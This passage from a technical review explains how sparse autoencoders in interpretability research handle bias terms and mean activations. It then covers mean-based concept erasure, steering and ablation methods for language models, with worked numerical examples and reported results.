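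Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* gives a rough idea of how well a constant alone can stand in for a model's activations. Nanda trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on another one-layer model and replaced the real activations with its reconstructions. This recovered 92% of the loss increase caused by setting all these activations to zero. Replacing every activation with the mean recovered 25%, so an autoencoder with no working features could reach that score by always outputting the mean.

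### Why Bricken and colleagues subtracted it

They added the pre-encoder bias after testing the autoencoder on toy problems whose data included a bias. The autoencoder did not produce the "bounce plots" from their earlier work until they added a learned bias to both the decoder output and the encoder input. They list this change first among their modifications to a standard autoencoder, which are in rough order of importance. They write that they ran no rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) and offer intuition and anecdotal evidence instead.

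The toy result does not show which of the two additions was necessary. Data with a large constant part clearly need a decoder bias, for the reason given in the example. Testing whether they also need the subtraction would require keeping the decoder bias and dropping only the subtraction.

Bricken and colleagues say that observations by Marius Hobbhahn motivated these investigations, but they don't specify which ones. Hobbhahn's 2023 post *more findings on memorization and double descent* examines small networks that reconstruct their inputs, and two of its findings concern biases. One is that, in a model that compresses its input and expands it again, the results changed substantially if the bias did not start at zero.

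The other finding is about a network with a ReLU in its hidden layer. Before the bias was added, the hidden values of different inputs formed a circle around the origin. A positive bias moved the circle into the quadrant where both coordinates are positive. If the hidden values are (cos θ, sin θ), with angles spread evenly, ReLU leaves only a quarter of them unchanged and sets at least one coordinate of the rest to zero. If (1, 1) is added first, ReLU changes none of them, and the output bias can compensate for the shift.

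This second bias corresponds to b_e, since the network adds it after multiplying by the encoder weights. The post therefore supports the general view that small autoencoders depend on their biases and on the initial values of those biases, but it gives weaker support for subtracting a constant from the input.

### The geometric median

Bricken and colleagues start b_d at the geometric median of the dataset, the point m with the smallest summed distance to all the activations:

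m = the minimizer of Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m‖.

The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances instead. In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

The difference is clearest in how strongly each point pulls on the center. Setting the derivative of the summed distance to zero gives

Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)/‖xᵢ − m‖ = 0,

provided m is not itself a data point. Each term is a vector of length 1, so every point pulls equally hard however far away it is. For the mean, the pull grows in proportion to the distance.

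There is no general formula for m, but Weiszfeld's algorithm, from 1937, finds it by repeated averaging. It treats the distances in the equation above as fixed, solves for m, and then updates the distances:

new m = Σᵢ (xᵢ/‖xᵢ − m‖) / Σᵢ (1/‖xᵢ − m‖).

This is a weighted average in which distant points count less. If m equals a data point, the formula divides by zero, so programs usually add a small constant to each distance.

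Suppose four points are close together, at (9, 3), (11, 3), (10, 2) and (10, 4), and an outlier is at (1000, 3). Their mean is (208, 3), far from all of them. By symmetry, the geometric median has a second coordinate of 3, so it is (10 + t, 3) for some t. The pulls from the points at 9 and 11 cancel. The outlier pulls right with strength 1, and the other two points together pull left with strength 2t/√(t² + 1). These balance when t = 1/√3, so the geometric median is about (10.58, 3). Moving the outlier to (1,000,000, 3) would move the mean's first coordinate to about 200,000 but would not change the geometric median.

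When Weiszfeld's algorithm starts from the mean, the first coordinate of its estimate goes from 208 to 68.2, 25.2, 13.9, 11.1 and 10.9. It then approaches 10.58 more slowly because the nearby point at 11 gets a very large weight.

Bricken and colleagues do not explain why they chose the geometric median. Robustness to outliers is an obvious reason, since a few extreme tokens can dominate the mean. Another possible reason is that b_d should represent an activation with its features off. A strong feature that is active on a few tokens pulls the mean toward itself in proportion to its strength, but its pull on the geometric median is limited.

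Either advantage applies only at the start of training. Training then changes b_d to reduce the squared error, which gives outliers their full weight. Experiments in 2026 compared the mean and the median directly.

### Removing the subtraction by algebra

Multiplying out the encoder's input gives

W_e(x − b_d) + b_e = W_e x + (b_e − W_e b_d).

The term in parentheses is a constant vector with one number per feature, so it can serve as the encoder bias of an autoencoder that omits the subtraction. With the same decoder, this autoencoder has the same features and reconstructions on every input. Adding W_e b_d to the encoder bias reverses the conversion. The pre-encoder bias therefore adds no expressive power as long as the encoder has a free bias.

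Subtracting the decoder bias b_d from the input before encoding makes an autoencoder easier to adapt to shifted data. If every activation moves by c, adding c to b_d restores the original features exactly. Without the subtraction, b_d must change by c and the encoder bias b_e by −W_e c, just as a probe's intercept changes by −w·c.

The same identity appears in older work on neural networks. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a two-layer network that learns the probability distribution of binary data. *How to Center Binary Deep Boltzmann Machines* (Melchior, Fischer and Wiskott, 2013) describes how it learns images of handwritten digits better than the same images with black and white swapped. The two tasks are equally hard in principle, because simple algebra converts a machine for one into an equally good machine for the other. The difference in learning comes from the gradients used in training.

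Melchior and colleagues subtract an offset μ from the inputs. Changing the offset to μ′ requires adding Wᵀ(μ′ − μ) to the hidden biases. Setting μ′ = 0 gives the identity above in different notation. They show that this centering gives an equivalent parameterization for neural networks in general. In their experiments, centering improved training, including for autoencoders.

The effect on a sparse autoencoder's gradients is easy to calculate. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to one feature's score on a token x, where the score is the number that goes into the ReLU. Without the subtraction, a gradient step of size η changes the feature's encoder weights by −ηgx and its bias by −ηg. Its score on another token y then changes by

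−ηg(x·y + 1).

With the subtraction, (x − b_d)·(y − b_d) takes the place of x·y, apart from the effect of changes in b_d itself.

In the example, suppose x is the mean of class A, (10, 4), and y is the mean of class B, (10, 2). Without the subtraction, a step based on x changes the score by −117ηg at x and −109ηg at y. With b_d = (10, 3), the changes are −2ηg and 0. The uncentered feature can still learn to tell the classes apart, but each step for one class has 93% as much effect on the other. In a language model whose activations have an average cosine similarity of 0.95, an update based on one token changes the scores of most unrelated tokens almost as much as that token's own score. These ratios hold for plain gradient descent, but all the autoencoders in this section use Adam, which rescales each parameter's step.

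The subtraction does not change the best decoder bias at the end of training. Tying the two biases adds −W_eᵀ times the average of g over all tokens to the gradient of b_d. This average is also the gradient of b_e, so it is zero at a minimum of the loss. The added term is therefore zero there too, and b_d = μ − W_d f̄ holds with or without the subtraction.

### A negative bias hidden in the weights

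In *Towards Monosemanticity*, most features of the very wide autoencoders fell into an "ultralow density cluster". They activated extremely rarely, on the order of one token in ten million in one run, and almost none had a clear interpretation. Nanda found a similar cluster, containing about 60% of the features, whose encoder vectors were nearly identical. Of these vectors, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average. The same encoder direction appeared in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start, but the features' decoder vectors pointed in all directions.

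Nanda could not work out what the shared direction meant. Forcing the encoder to avoid it produced a new cluster with a new shared direction. A commenter on the post suggested that the clustered features were dying. Whenever such a feature is active, the penalty pushes it to be less active, so all of them would move toward whatever encoder direction keeps them inactive on nearly all the data.

The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* traced the direction to the pre-encoder bias. The rare features have almost all their encoder weight on a few of the language model's neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. After the autoencoder subtracts b_d, each of these neurons has a nearly constant nonzero value. An encoder weight with the opposite sign therefore lowers the feature's score by a nearly constant amount, as a more negative encoder bias would.

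Suppose ten such neurons are always close to 0, and b_d is 0.1 in each of their coordinates. The encoder then receives −0.1 from each. If a feature has a weight of 0.5 on all ten, these inputs lower its score by 0.5 on every token. If the feature's visible bias b_e is −0.2, the folding identity gives an effective bias b_e − W_e b_d of −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7.

This could explain why, as the commenter on Nanda's post observed, the rare features had large negative biases in Anthropic's autoencoder but not in Nanda's. If Nanda's autoencoder also subtracted b_d, part of the negative bias could have been in the weights, where a plot of b_e would not show it.

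The encoder can use the weak neurons as a hidden bias only if b_d differs from their usual values. If b_d matched those values exactly, their values after subtraction would average zero and no weight on them could act as a bias. Leaving out the subtraction helps with neurons whose raw values are near zero, but an activation dimension that stays near 1,000 on every token would then give the encoder a much stronger hidden bias. A probe without an intercept uses such dimensions in the same way.

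Anthropic also found that almost every other feature put similar weights on the weak neurons. The rare features stood out because they had almost no weight on anything else. Anthropic concluded that the underlying problem was the sparsity penalty, which killed features before they found a useful direction. On this account, the hidden bias explains why the dying features look alike, but the subtraction did not kill them.

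### Anthropic drops the subtraction

Two months later, the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described a new training setup with the encoder

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e).

The decoder still adds b_d, but the encoder no longer subtracts it, and both biases start at zero. At the end of training, fewer than 1% of features were dead, meaning they had not activated in 10 million samples. Anthropic trained autoencoders with millions of features this way, whereas the 2023 setup often produced many dead or nearly identical features at large sizes.

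The improvement shows that an autoencoder can avoid dead features without the subtraction, at least on the models Anthropic tested. It doesn't show that dropping the subtraction helped, because several other things changed too. The encoder now started as the transpose of the decoder, so each feature initially detected the same direction it wrote. The sparsity penalty rose gradually from zero over the first 5% of training. Anthropic believed the most important change was letting the decoder columns have any length and multiplying each feature's penalty by the length of its column. Anthropic had not tested every decision separately and gave no specific reason for removing the subtraction. It generally adopted changes that lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that made the setup simpler at about the same loss, so it may have removed the subtraction only because it was unnecessary.

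### OpenAI keeps the geometric median

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) also subtracted b_d before the encoder and initialized it to the geometric median, which they computed on a sample of the data. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million features and read activations from GPT-4. Before subtracting b_d, they subtracted the average of each activation's coordinates from that activation and scaled the result to length 1. Like LayerNorm, this does not remove the mean shared across activations, so b_d could still remove it.

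They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k highest feature scores on each token and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d)).

This formula has no encoder bias, b_e. On GPT-2 small, with about 131,000 features and k = 32, removing b_e did not change the final reconstruction error. It slightly slowed training, though Gao and colleagues suspected that the learning rate might be responsible.

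Without b_e, the subtraction is no longer redundant, because −W_e b_d is the encoder's only constant term. Suppose the two features from the example have encoder vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1), and k = 1. If the encoder subtracts (10, 3), it selects the first feature on the mean of class A, where the scores are 1 and −1, and the second on the mean of class B. Without the subtraction, the scores are 4 and −4 for A and 2 and −2 for B, so the encoder always selects the first feature and the second is dead.

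Subtracting a good center did not prevent dead features by itself. Gao and colleagues used two remedies. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. With neither remedy, up to 90% of features were dead in tests on GPT-2 small with about 2 million features. With both, only 7% were dead in the 16-million-feature autoencoder. The tests did not include a version without the subtraction. Anthropic's April setup also starts the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so this may have done more to keep features alive there than any change to the biases.

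Gao and colleagues also account for the constant in their evaluation. They divide the reconstruction error by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so an autoencoder with no features and b_d = μ scores 1, which means it explains nothing. If they divided by the average squared length instead, that autoencoder could appear to explain 85% or more of the activations in a model such as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

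### Google DeepMind folds it away

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. These use JumpReLU, which passes a score through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold θ and otherwise outputs zero. During training, the encoder subtracts b_d. Both biases start at zero, so the offsets on the first step are the same as in Anthropic's April setup, and the subtraction has an effect only once b_d moves away from zero.

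The learning rate gives an estimate of how long b_d takes to reach the mean activation. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate per step while its gradient keeps the same sign. Lieberum and colleagues scale the activations to an average squared length of 1 and use a learning rate of 0.00007. Even if the mean had length 1 and lay entirely in one coordinate, b_d would need only about 15,000 steps to reach it. Training on 4 billion tokens takes nearly a million steps, and the sparsity penalty does not reach full strength until step 10,000, so starting at zero probably does little harm here.

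The same estimate is less favorable for Anthropic's April setup, which scales activations to an average length of √d, where d is the number of coordinates, and uses a default learning rate of 0.00005. A coordinate with a mean of 10 would then need 200,000 steps, the entire default run. Features active on every token could represent the mean in the meantime, but they would incur the sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues note that, in theory, the learning rate for b_d should grow with the length of the activations, but they found that a very wide range of values worked about equally well in practice.

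After training, Lieberum and colleagues remove both the subtraction and the scaling. If C is the number by which they divided the raw activations, the released parameters are

b_e′ = C b_e − C W_e b_d,

b_d′ = C b_d,

θ′ = Cθ.

These follow from the folding identity and from multiplying every score by C. For example, if C = 10, the mean of class A changes from (10, 4) to (1, 0.4). Let b_d = (1, 0.3). A feature with encoder vector (0, 1) and b_e = 0 then has a score of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 at that mean. After folding, b_e′ is −3, and the raw activation (10, 4) gives a score of 4 − 3 = 1, ten times the original.

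Code that still subtracts the decoder bias will subtract it twice when run with these autoencoders. In the example, the score would be 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, and the feature would be off when it should be on. Comparing the encoder biases of autoencoders from different groups also requires converting the autoencoders to the same form.

Lieberum and colleagues also trained transcoders, which predict the output of a network's MLP layer from its input. For these, they did not subtract the decoder bias from the input, even during training, because the input and output lie in different spaces. The decoder bias is near the center of the outputs, so it would be the wrong vector to subtract from the inputs. The encoder bias can still cancel the effect of the input mean.

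The choice of center may also matter less for these autoencoders than it did in 2023. Lieberum and colleagues leave out the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, and many models have their largest outliers at the first token. Without such outliers, the mean and the geometric median are usually closer together.

### Setting each feature's firing rate

Anthropic's January 2025 *Circuits Updates* described another setup without the subtraction. The decoder bias again starts at zero, but Anthropic sets each feature's initial encoder bias so that the feature is active on a fraction 10,000/m of a sample of activations, where m is the number of features. About 10,000 features are active on each token at the start, and training gradually reduces this number.

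This calculation cancels the shared mean separately for each feature. Suppose an autoencoder has an activation threshold of 1.1 and a million features, so that each should be active on 1% of tokens. If one feature's scores are roughly Gaussian with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, the top 1% lie above 54.7, so its bias must be about −53.5. Another feature with the same spread but a mean of −50 needs a bias of about 46.5. If both biases were zero, the first feature would be active on every token and the second on none.

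If all the activations moved by c, the calculated biases would change by −W_e c, and the same features would be active on each token. At the start of training, calculating the biases this way therefore has the same effect as subtracting a center, and it also controls how often each feature is active. The method works for transcoders too, because it never subtracts an output-space vector from the input. But the later gradients still contain the uncentered activations.

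Anthropic considers this starting point important for avoiding dead features, and it found a small penalty on inactive features "extremely helpful" for the same purpose. But it reports no extensive tests of the setup's individual parts.

| Setup | Encoder subtracts b_d | b_d starts at | Main measures against dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Geometric median | Periodically resetting dead features |
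| Anthropic, April 2024 | No | Zero | Encoder starts as decoder transpose, gradual penalty |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Geometric median | Encoder starts as decoder transpose, extra loss |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | In training only | Zero | Encoder starts as decoder transpose, gradual penalty |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | No | Zero | Target firing rates, penalty on inactive features |

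No two of these setups differ only in the subtraction, so comparing their numbers of dead features cannot isolate its effect. A controlled test has to vary only the center, as Simon and colleagues did in 2026.

### A separate bias for each token

All these designs use one decoder bias for every token. Tokenized SAEs, which Thomas Dooms and Daniel Wilhelm proposed in 2024, add a learned vector T for each entry in the language model's vocabulary:

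x̂ = W_d f + b_d + T[token].

The table T supplies what the activations of a token such as "the" have in common, so the features only need to represent what the context adds. This could free up many features, since Bricken and colleagues found hundreds that responded to "the" in particular contexts, such as physics or mathematics. With the features held fixed, the best T[token] is the average of what b_d and the features leave unexplained on that token. Using a separate vector for each token resembles using separate means for "Yes" and "No" in Contrast-Consistent Search.

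The table T is much larger than an ordinary bias. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and activations of length 768, so T contains about 38.6 million numbers. Subtracting T[token] in the encoder as well would add expressive power, unlike subtracting b_d. It would add −W_e T[token] to the feature scores, and this term differs from token to token, so no single encoder bias could replace it.

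## 2023 to 2026: edits that match or restore means

Developers do not always want to erase a concept. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery* that a model that can no longer tell toxic text from harmless text may produce more toxic text. Steering instead moves activations of one class toward another, for example from toxic to harmless. The simplest steering edit is purely an offset, a constant vector added to the activations.

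### A safe direction when the model's own is unknown

Suppose a model represents a concept by a linear score β·x + α, where x is the activation. Adding a vector u to x changes the score by β·u, whatever the values of α and x. For a given length, the u that changes the score most points along β, but researchers usually have only labelled examples and don't know β.

In a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, Nora Belrose asks which direction is safest in that case. She assumes that the model's score is linear and predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant guess. She also assumes that the loss is convex, and that raising the score never increases the loss on a positive example or reduces it on a negative one. The labels may be noisy or describe a concept that only correlates with the model's own. Labels for truth, for instance, may reflect human misconceptions.

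Under these assumptions, β·δ is always positive, where δ is the difference of class means. If β·δ were zero or negative, the average score on positive examples would be no higher than on negative ones. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the scores in each class with their class average cannot increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, because this never lowers the score of a positive example or raises the score of a negative one. Every example then has the same score, so the original scores could not have had a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

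A step along δ therefore raises every score that meets the assumptions, while a step in any other direction lowers at least one of them. In the two-dimensional example with correlated noise, the probe direction is (−0.08, 1) and δ is (0, 2). A score with weights proportional to (20, 1) has a positive product with δ, and Belrose proves that any such score beats a constant guess once it has a suitable scale and intercept. But a step along the probe direction changes this score in proportion to −0.08 × 20 + 1 = −0.6, so the edit lowers the score when it should raise it.

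The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect. The effect would be small if the weights β were tiny or almost at right angles to δ. The worst case is also rather extreme, because a score with weights (20, 1) has an AUROC of about 0.506 and so barely tracks the concept. A researcher who knows the model's score is accurate could reasonably prefer another direction.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) also supports using the average difference, with a simpler case in which each positive activation equals its negative partner plus a fixed vector. The average difference then recovers that vector exactly, while a classifier's weights may only approximate its direction. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance, can fail completely if it centers the differences first, because centering subtracts their mean, which is the fixed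 vector.

### Oracle LEACE

Belrose's next post for EleutherAI turns from steering to erasure and derives oracle LEACE, the version that uses the label Z of each activation it edits:

X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z]),

where Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the labels and ⁺ again marks a pseudoinverse. No smaller edit removes all linear information about Z.

The formula reverses the usual probe and predicts the activation from the label by least squares. With one-hot labels, the best prediction for a member of class j is the class mean μ_j. Oracle LEACE subtracts this prediction and adds back the shared mean:

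X′ = X − μ_j + μ.

Each class moves by its own constant, and all the class means end up at μ. We can check this by computing Cov(X′, Z) = Σ_XZ − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ Σ_ZZ = 0.

For two classes, with class 1 making up a fraction π of the data, the formula becomes X + (π − Z)δ. If class A in the original example is nine times as frequent as B, the second coordinate falls by 0.2 for every member of A and rises by 1.8 for every member of B, so both class means become 3.8. The average squared edit is 0.36, compared with 0.61 for LEACE.

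Because oracle LEACE's edit depends on the label, it can add information about the label to the data. Suppose a coordinate contains only whole numbers, and the means of two equally frequent classes differ by 0.5. Oracle LEACE adds 0.25 to one class and subtracts 0.25 from the other, so the digits after the decimal point identify the class perfectly. A neural network can use these digits, although a linear probe cannot. In preliminary experiments, Belrose found that networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The post therefore recommends oracle LEACE for models with frozen weights, which cannot learn to use the added information. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the label, because it computes its output from the activation alone.

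### Moving one class onto the other

The term E[Z] in oracle LEACE determines where the class means match. Without it, the two-class formula is X − Zδ, a steering edit that moves class 1 onto class 0 and leaves class 0 where it is. The class means still match, but at μ₀ instead of μ.

Singh and colleagues consider edits that apply an affine map Wx + b to a source class and leave the target class unchanged. They prove that, among the maps that make the two class means equal, adding the target mean minus the source mean to every source point gives the smallest average squared change.

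The same decomposition that gave the best offset for an eraser gives a short proof. Write a source activation as μ_s + x̃, where μ_s is the source mean and x̃ averages to zero, and let μ_t be the target mean. If the map sends μ_s to μ_t, the change is (W − I)x̃ + (μ_t − μ_s), and its average squared length is

E‖(W − I)x̃‖² + ‖μ_t − μ_s‖².

The second term is fixed and the first is zero when W is the identity matrix I, so the best edit is the translation x + μ_t − μ_s. It is the only solution if the source class varies in every direction. Otherwise, W can be anything in the directions where the source class is constant, provided b offsets the effect.

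In the example, the edit subtracts 2 from the second coordinate of every member of A. If the classes are equally frequent, the average squared edit is 2, because half of the activations move by 2. This is twice the average for oracle LEACE, which moves every activation by 1.

The shared mean cancels from the translation, but the choice of which activations to translate still depends on an offset. For text generation, Singh and colleagues edit an activation only if it is closer to the source mean than to the target mean. This rule is a linear probe with weights δ and a midpoint threshold, which is 3 in the example. They report that it selects activations better than trained classifiers do.

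Matching the means also doesn't ensure that the translation suits each activation. *Curveball Steering* (2026) divides the activations of one class into clusters and computes a steering vector for each. Many of these vectors differ substantially from the overall difference of means. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a neural network that generates particle-physics data, points out that individual responses to a difference-of-means vector can be large but cancel out when averaged.

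### Matching covariances as well

Two classes with the same mean can still differ in spread. Singh and colleagues' second edit, MiMiC (short for "minimally modified counterfactuals"), gives the source class the target's covariance matrix as well as its mean. If Σ_s and Σ_t are the covariance matrices within the two classes, the map is

x → μ_t + W(x − μ_s),

W = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2).

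The edited source class has covariance WΣ_sW, in which the outer factors cancel to leave Σ_t, as required. If the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, W multiplies each one by its standard deviation in the target class divided by that in the source class.

Suppose the noise in the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5 in class A, as before, but 1 in class B. MiMiC moves A onto B by leaving the first coordinate unchanged and sending the second to 2 + 2(x₂ − 4). An activation whose second coordinate is 4.5, one standard deviation above A's mean, moves to 3, one standard deviation above B's mean.

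The constant is essential here because multiplying by W alone would move A's mean from 4 to 8, further from B's mean than it started. Without the constant, a coordinate with a mean of 1,000 would move by 100 even if the two standard deviations differed by only 10%.

MiMiC is also more sensitive than a translation to a shift in the data. If both classes move by the same vector c after fitting, the translation still takes one class mean exactly to the other, but MiMiC misses the target mean by (W − I)c. In the example, a shift of 1 in the second coordinate makes it miss by 1.

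MiMiC's formula was already known from optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Knott and Smith showed in 1984 that, when both distributions are Gaussian, this formula minimizes the average squared distance that points move. For other distributions, MiMiC still matches the means and covariances, but other properties may still differ.

Matching both the mean and the covariance also prevents the classes from clustering, on average. The average squared distance between two independent members of the source class is twice that class's total variance. Between one member of each class, it is the sum of the two total variances plus the squared distance between the means. MiMiC makes these two averages equal. A translation removes only the distance between the means, so the averages can still differ if the total variances do.

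### Bias and toxicity experiments

Singh and colleagues tested both edits on short biographies covering 28 professions. They moved biographies of men onto those of women, using a small neural network with 96.8% accuracy to decide which to move. They then trained a new classifier to predict profession. The table shows the root-mean-square gap in true-positive rates, which Belrose and colleagues also used to test LEACE.

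| Edit | BERT: gap | BERT: accuracy | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama-2-7B: gap | Llama-2-7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.168 | 67.6% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.093 | 67.0% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Translation | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.094 | 67.0% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| MiMiC | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.070 | 66.0% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

The translation applies only to biographies of men, so the new classifier's intercept cannot absorb it as it could an eraser's constant. The translation and LEACE have similar results, which makes sense because both equalize the class means. MiMiC reduces the gap further in all three models but lowers accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. After MiMiC, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbors share its gender label, which is close to chance.

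LEACE narrowed the gap on BERT much less here than in Belrose and colleagues' own biography experiment. The gap evidently depends on details of the setup, so comparisons within one experiment are more reliable.

Covariance matching did not always help. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues predicted the sentiment of tweets in two dialects of American English and varied the correlation between dialect and sentiment in the data. Without an edit, the classifier's bias grew with this correlation. Both edits removed this dependence about equally well.

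In the third experiment, Singh and colleagues applied the edits to GPT-2 Large as it generated text from 10,000 non-toxic prompts. They sampled 25 continuations for each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Edit | Average worst toxicity | Share rated toxic | Perplexity |
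|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 25% | 24.7 |
| Translation | 0.33 | 16% | 28.0 |
| MiMiC | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 |

DExperts, which relies on fine-tuned models, did better than either edit, with a worst toxicity of 0.21 and a perplexity of 27.2. Singh and colleagues suggest this may be because they fitted their edits to the last token of complete sentences but applied them at every generation step. If the mean differs between these positions, MiMiC's constant would be wrong in the way described above.

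### Replacing a component with a constant

To measure how much a model depends on a component, such as one attention head, researchers often replace the component's output with a constant and check how much the model's performance drops. This procedure is called ablation. The constant can be zero, the component's mean output over a dataset, its mean output over neutral inputs, or a value fitted to minimize the drop in performance.

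If the constant is a, the average squared change is

E‖x − a‖² = (total variance) + ‖a − μ‖².

As with an eraser's offset, replacing activations with their mean gives the smallest average squared change. Replacing them with zero adds the squared length of the mean to that change. In the original two-dimensional example, the average squared change is 26.25 with the mean and 135.25 with zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, describes mean ablation as removing only the part of a head's output that varies between inputs, whereas zero ablation also removes the constant part. The study still uses zero ablation, because its aim is to measure the effect of turning a head off completely, and because the forms of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished between groups of heads.

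Removing the mean can account for almost all of the damage from zeroing activations. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) examines registers, extra tokens that some image models process alongside the tokens for parts of the image. Zeroing the registers in DINOv3 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their mean activations gave 62.1%, and replacing them with registers from other images gave 62.0%. The model therefore needs typical register activations, but not the content specific to each image.

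Some components still look important under mean ablation. The token that summarizes the whole image carries information about the particular image, and when Parodi and colleagues replaced it with its mean, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as when they replaced it with zero.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can also have similar effects. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy lost under each method when the units most responsive to various grammatical phenomena are ablated. The correlation between the two losses was 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the seven model families, but only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations were close to zero in those five families but often not in GPT-2. However, if these averages pool many units, positive and negative values could cancel, so an average near zero doesn't show that the mean vector is close to zero.

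Replacing a component with zeros does not always exaggerate its importance. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tests sets of components that are supposed to explain a model's predictions. When it removes a set, the choice of replacement changes the result by at most seven percentage points. When it keeps the set and replaces everything else, zeros make the explanation look best, with 33% of predictions surviving, compared with 5% for means and 3% for values from other inputs.

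### Fitting the constant

Replacing a component with its mean minimizes the change to the component, but researchers usually care about the change to the model's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, show that the mean is also best for the output if the rest of the model is linear in the component and the loss is squared error. Otherwise it can be a poor choice. Suppose a component outputs +1 or −1 equally often and the next step squares it, so the result is always 1. Replacing the component with its mean, 0, changes the result to 0, while replacing it with either 1 or −1 leaves the result at 1.

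Li and Janson divide the possible damage into deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information, as the 0 does in this example. Any constant deletes all the component's information about the input, so differences in damage between constants come from spoofing. Their method, optimal ablation, starts from the mean and uses gradient descent to find the constant with the lowest loss. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits its constants in the same way, with up to 1,000 training steps.

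The comparison covers the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. The loss measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the original ones. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of components agrees with a more targeted test, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names.

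| Replacement | Average increase in loss | Rank correlation with targeted test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Value from another prompt | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean over prompts with random names | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Fitted constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

If the fitting works, the fitted constant must give the lowest loss, because no replacement that ignores the input can do better than the best constant. The size of the difference is therefore more informative than its direction. The average loss with the fitted constant is about one-twelfth of the loss with the mean, although for the median component it is one-third. By this measure, most of the damage under mean ablation comes from spoofing. The rank correlation is further evidence for the fitted constant, since the fitting did not use the targeted test.

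The two means give almost identical results here, probably because the prompts differ only in their names. The choice of mean can matter more when the neutral inputs form a distinct class. In the two-dimensional example with equally frequent classes, setting the second coordinate to the shared mean, 3, leaves an activation halfway between A and B, while setting it to 2 makes the activation look like a typical member of B. Affine concept editing resets a concept's component to a chosen reference value, then adds the desired amount of the concept.

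### Mean-centred steering vectors

A difference of class means requires two classes, but some behaviors have no obvious opposite. For example, a researcher with a set of fantasy stories may have no natural "anti-fantasy" set whose mean can be subtracted. Averaging the activations for the stories alone gives a vector that consists mostly of the shared mean.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation in such a collection as

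xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ,

where f is the behavior's direction, αᵢ its strength in example i, b the offset that all activations share, and vᵢ everything else. If the vᵢ average to zero, the mean of the collection approaches αf + b, where α is the average strength. Subtracting the mean activation for general training text, which approximates b, leaves αf. The result is again a difference of means, with general text as the second class.

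Jorgensen and colleagues computed vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories at one layer of GPT-2 XL and listed the five words or word pieces closest to each. Without centring, all three lists were the same: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", the science fiction list "interstellar", and the sports list "victorious".

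Centring also improved function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged activations from prompts that demonstrate each task and added the result at the last token of a new prompt. At layer 15 of GPT-J-6B, centring raised accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French.

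Part of this gain may come from the network's next normalization step. Adding the uncentred vector b + αf to an activation b + u, where u is the token-specific part, gives 2b + u + αf. If b is much longer than u and αf, normalization then shrinks both by about half, which a centred vector avoids.

That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because centring should then help most at the layers where the shared mean is largest. Jorgensen and colleagues found no such pattern, and at some layers centring did not help at all. Later work has still adopted the method, and *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) describes it as an important improvement for steering by addition.

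### MidSteer

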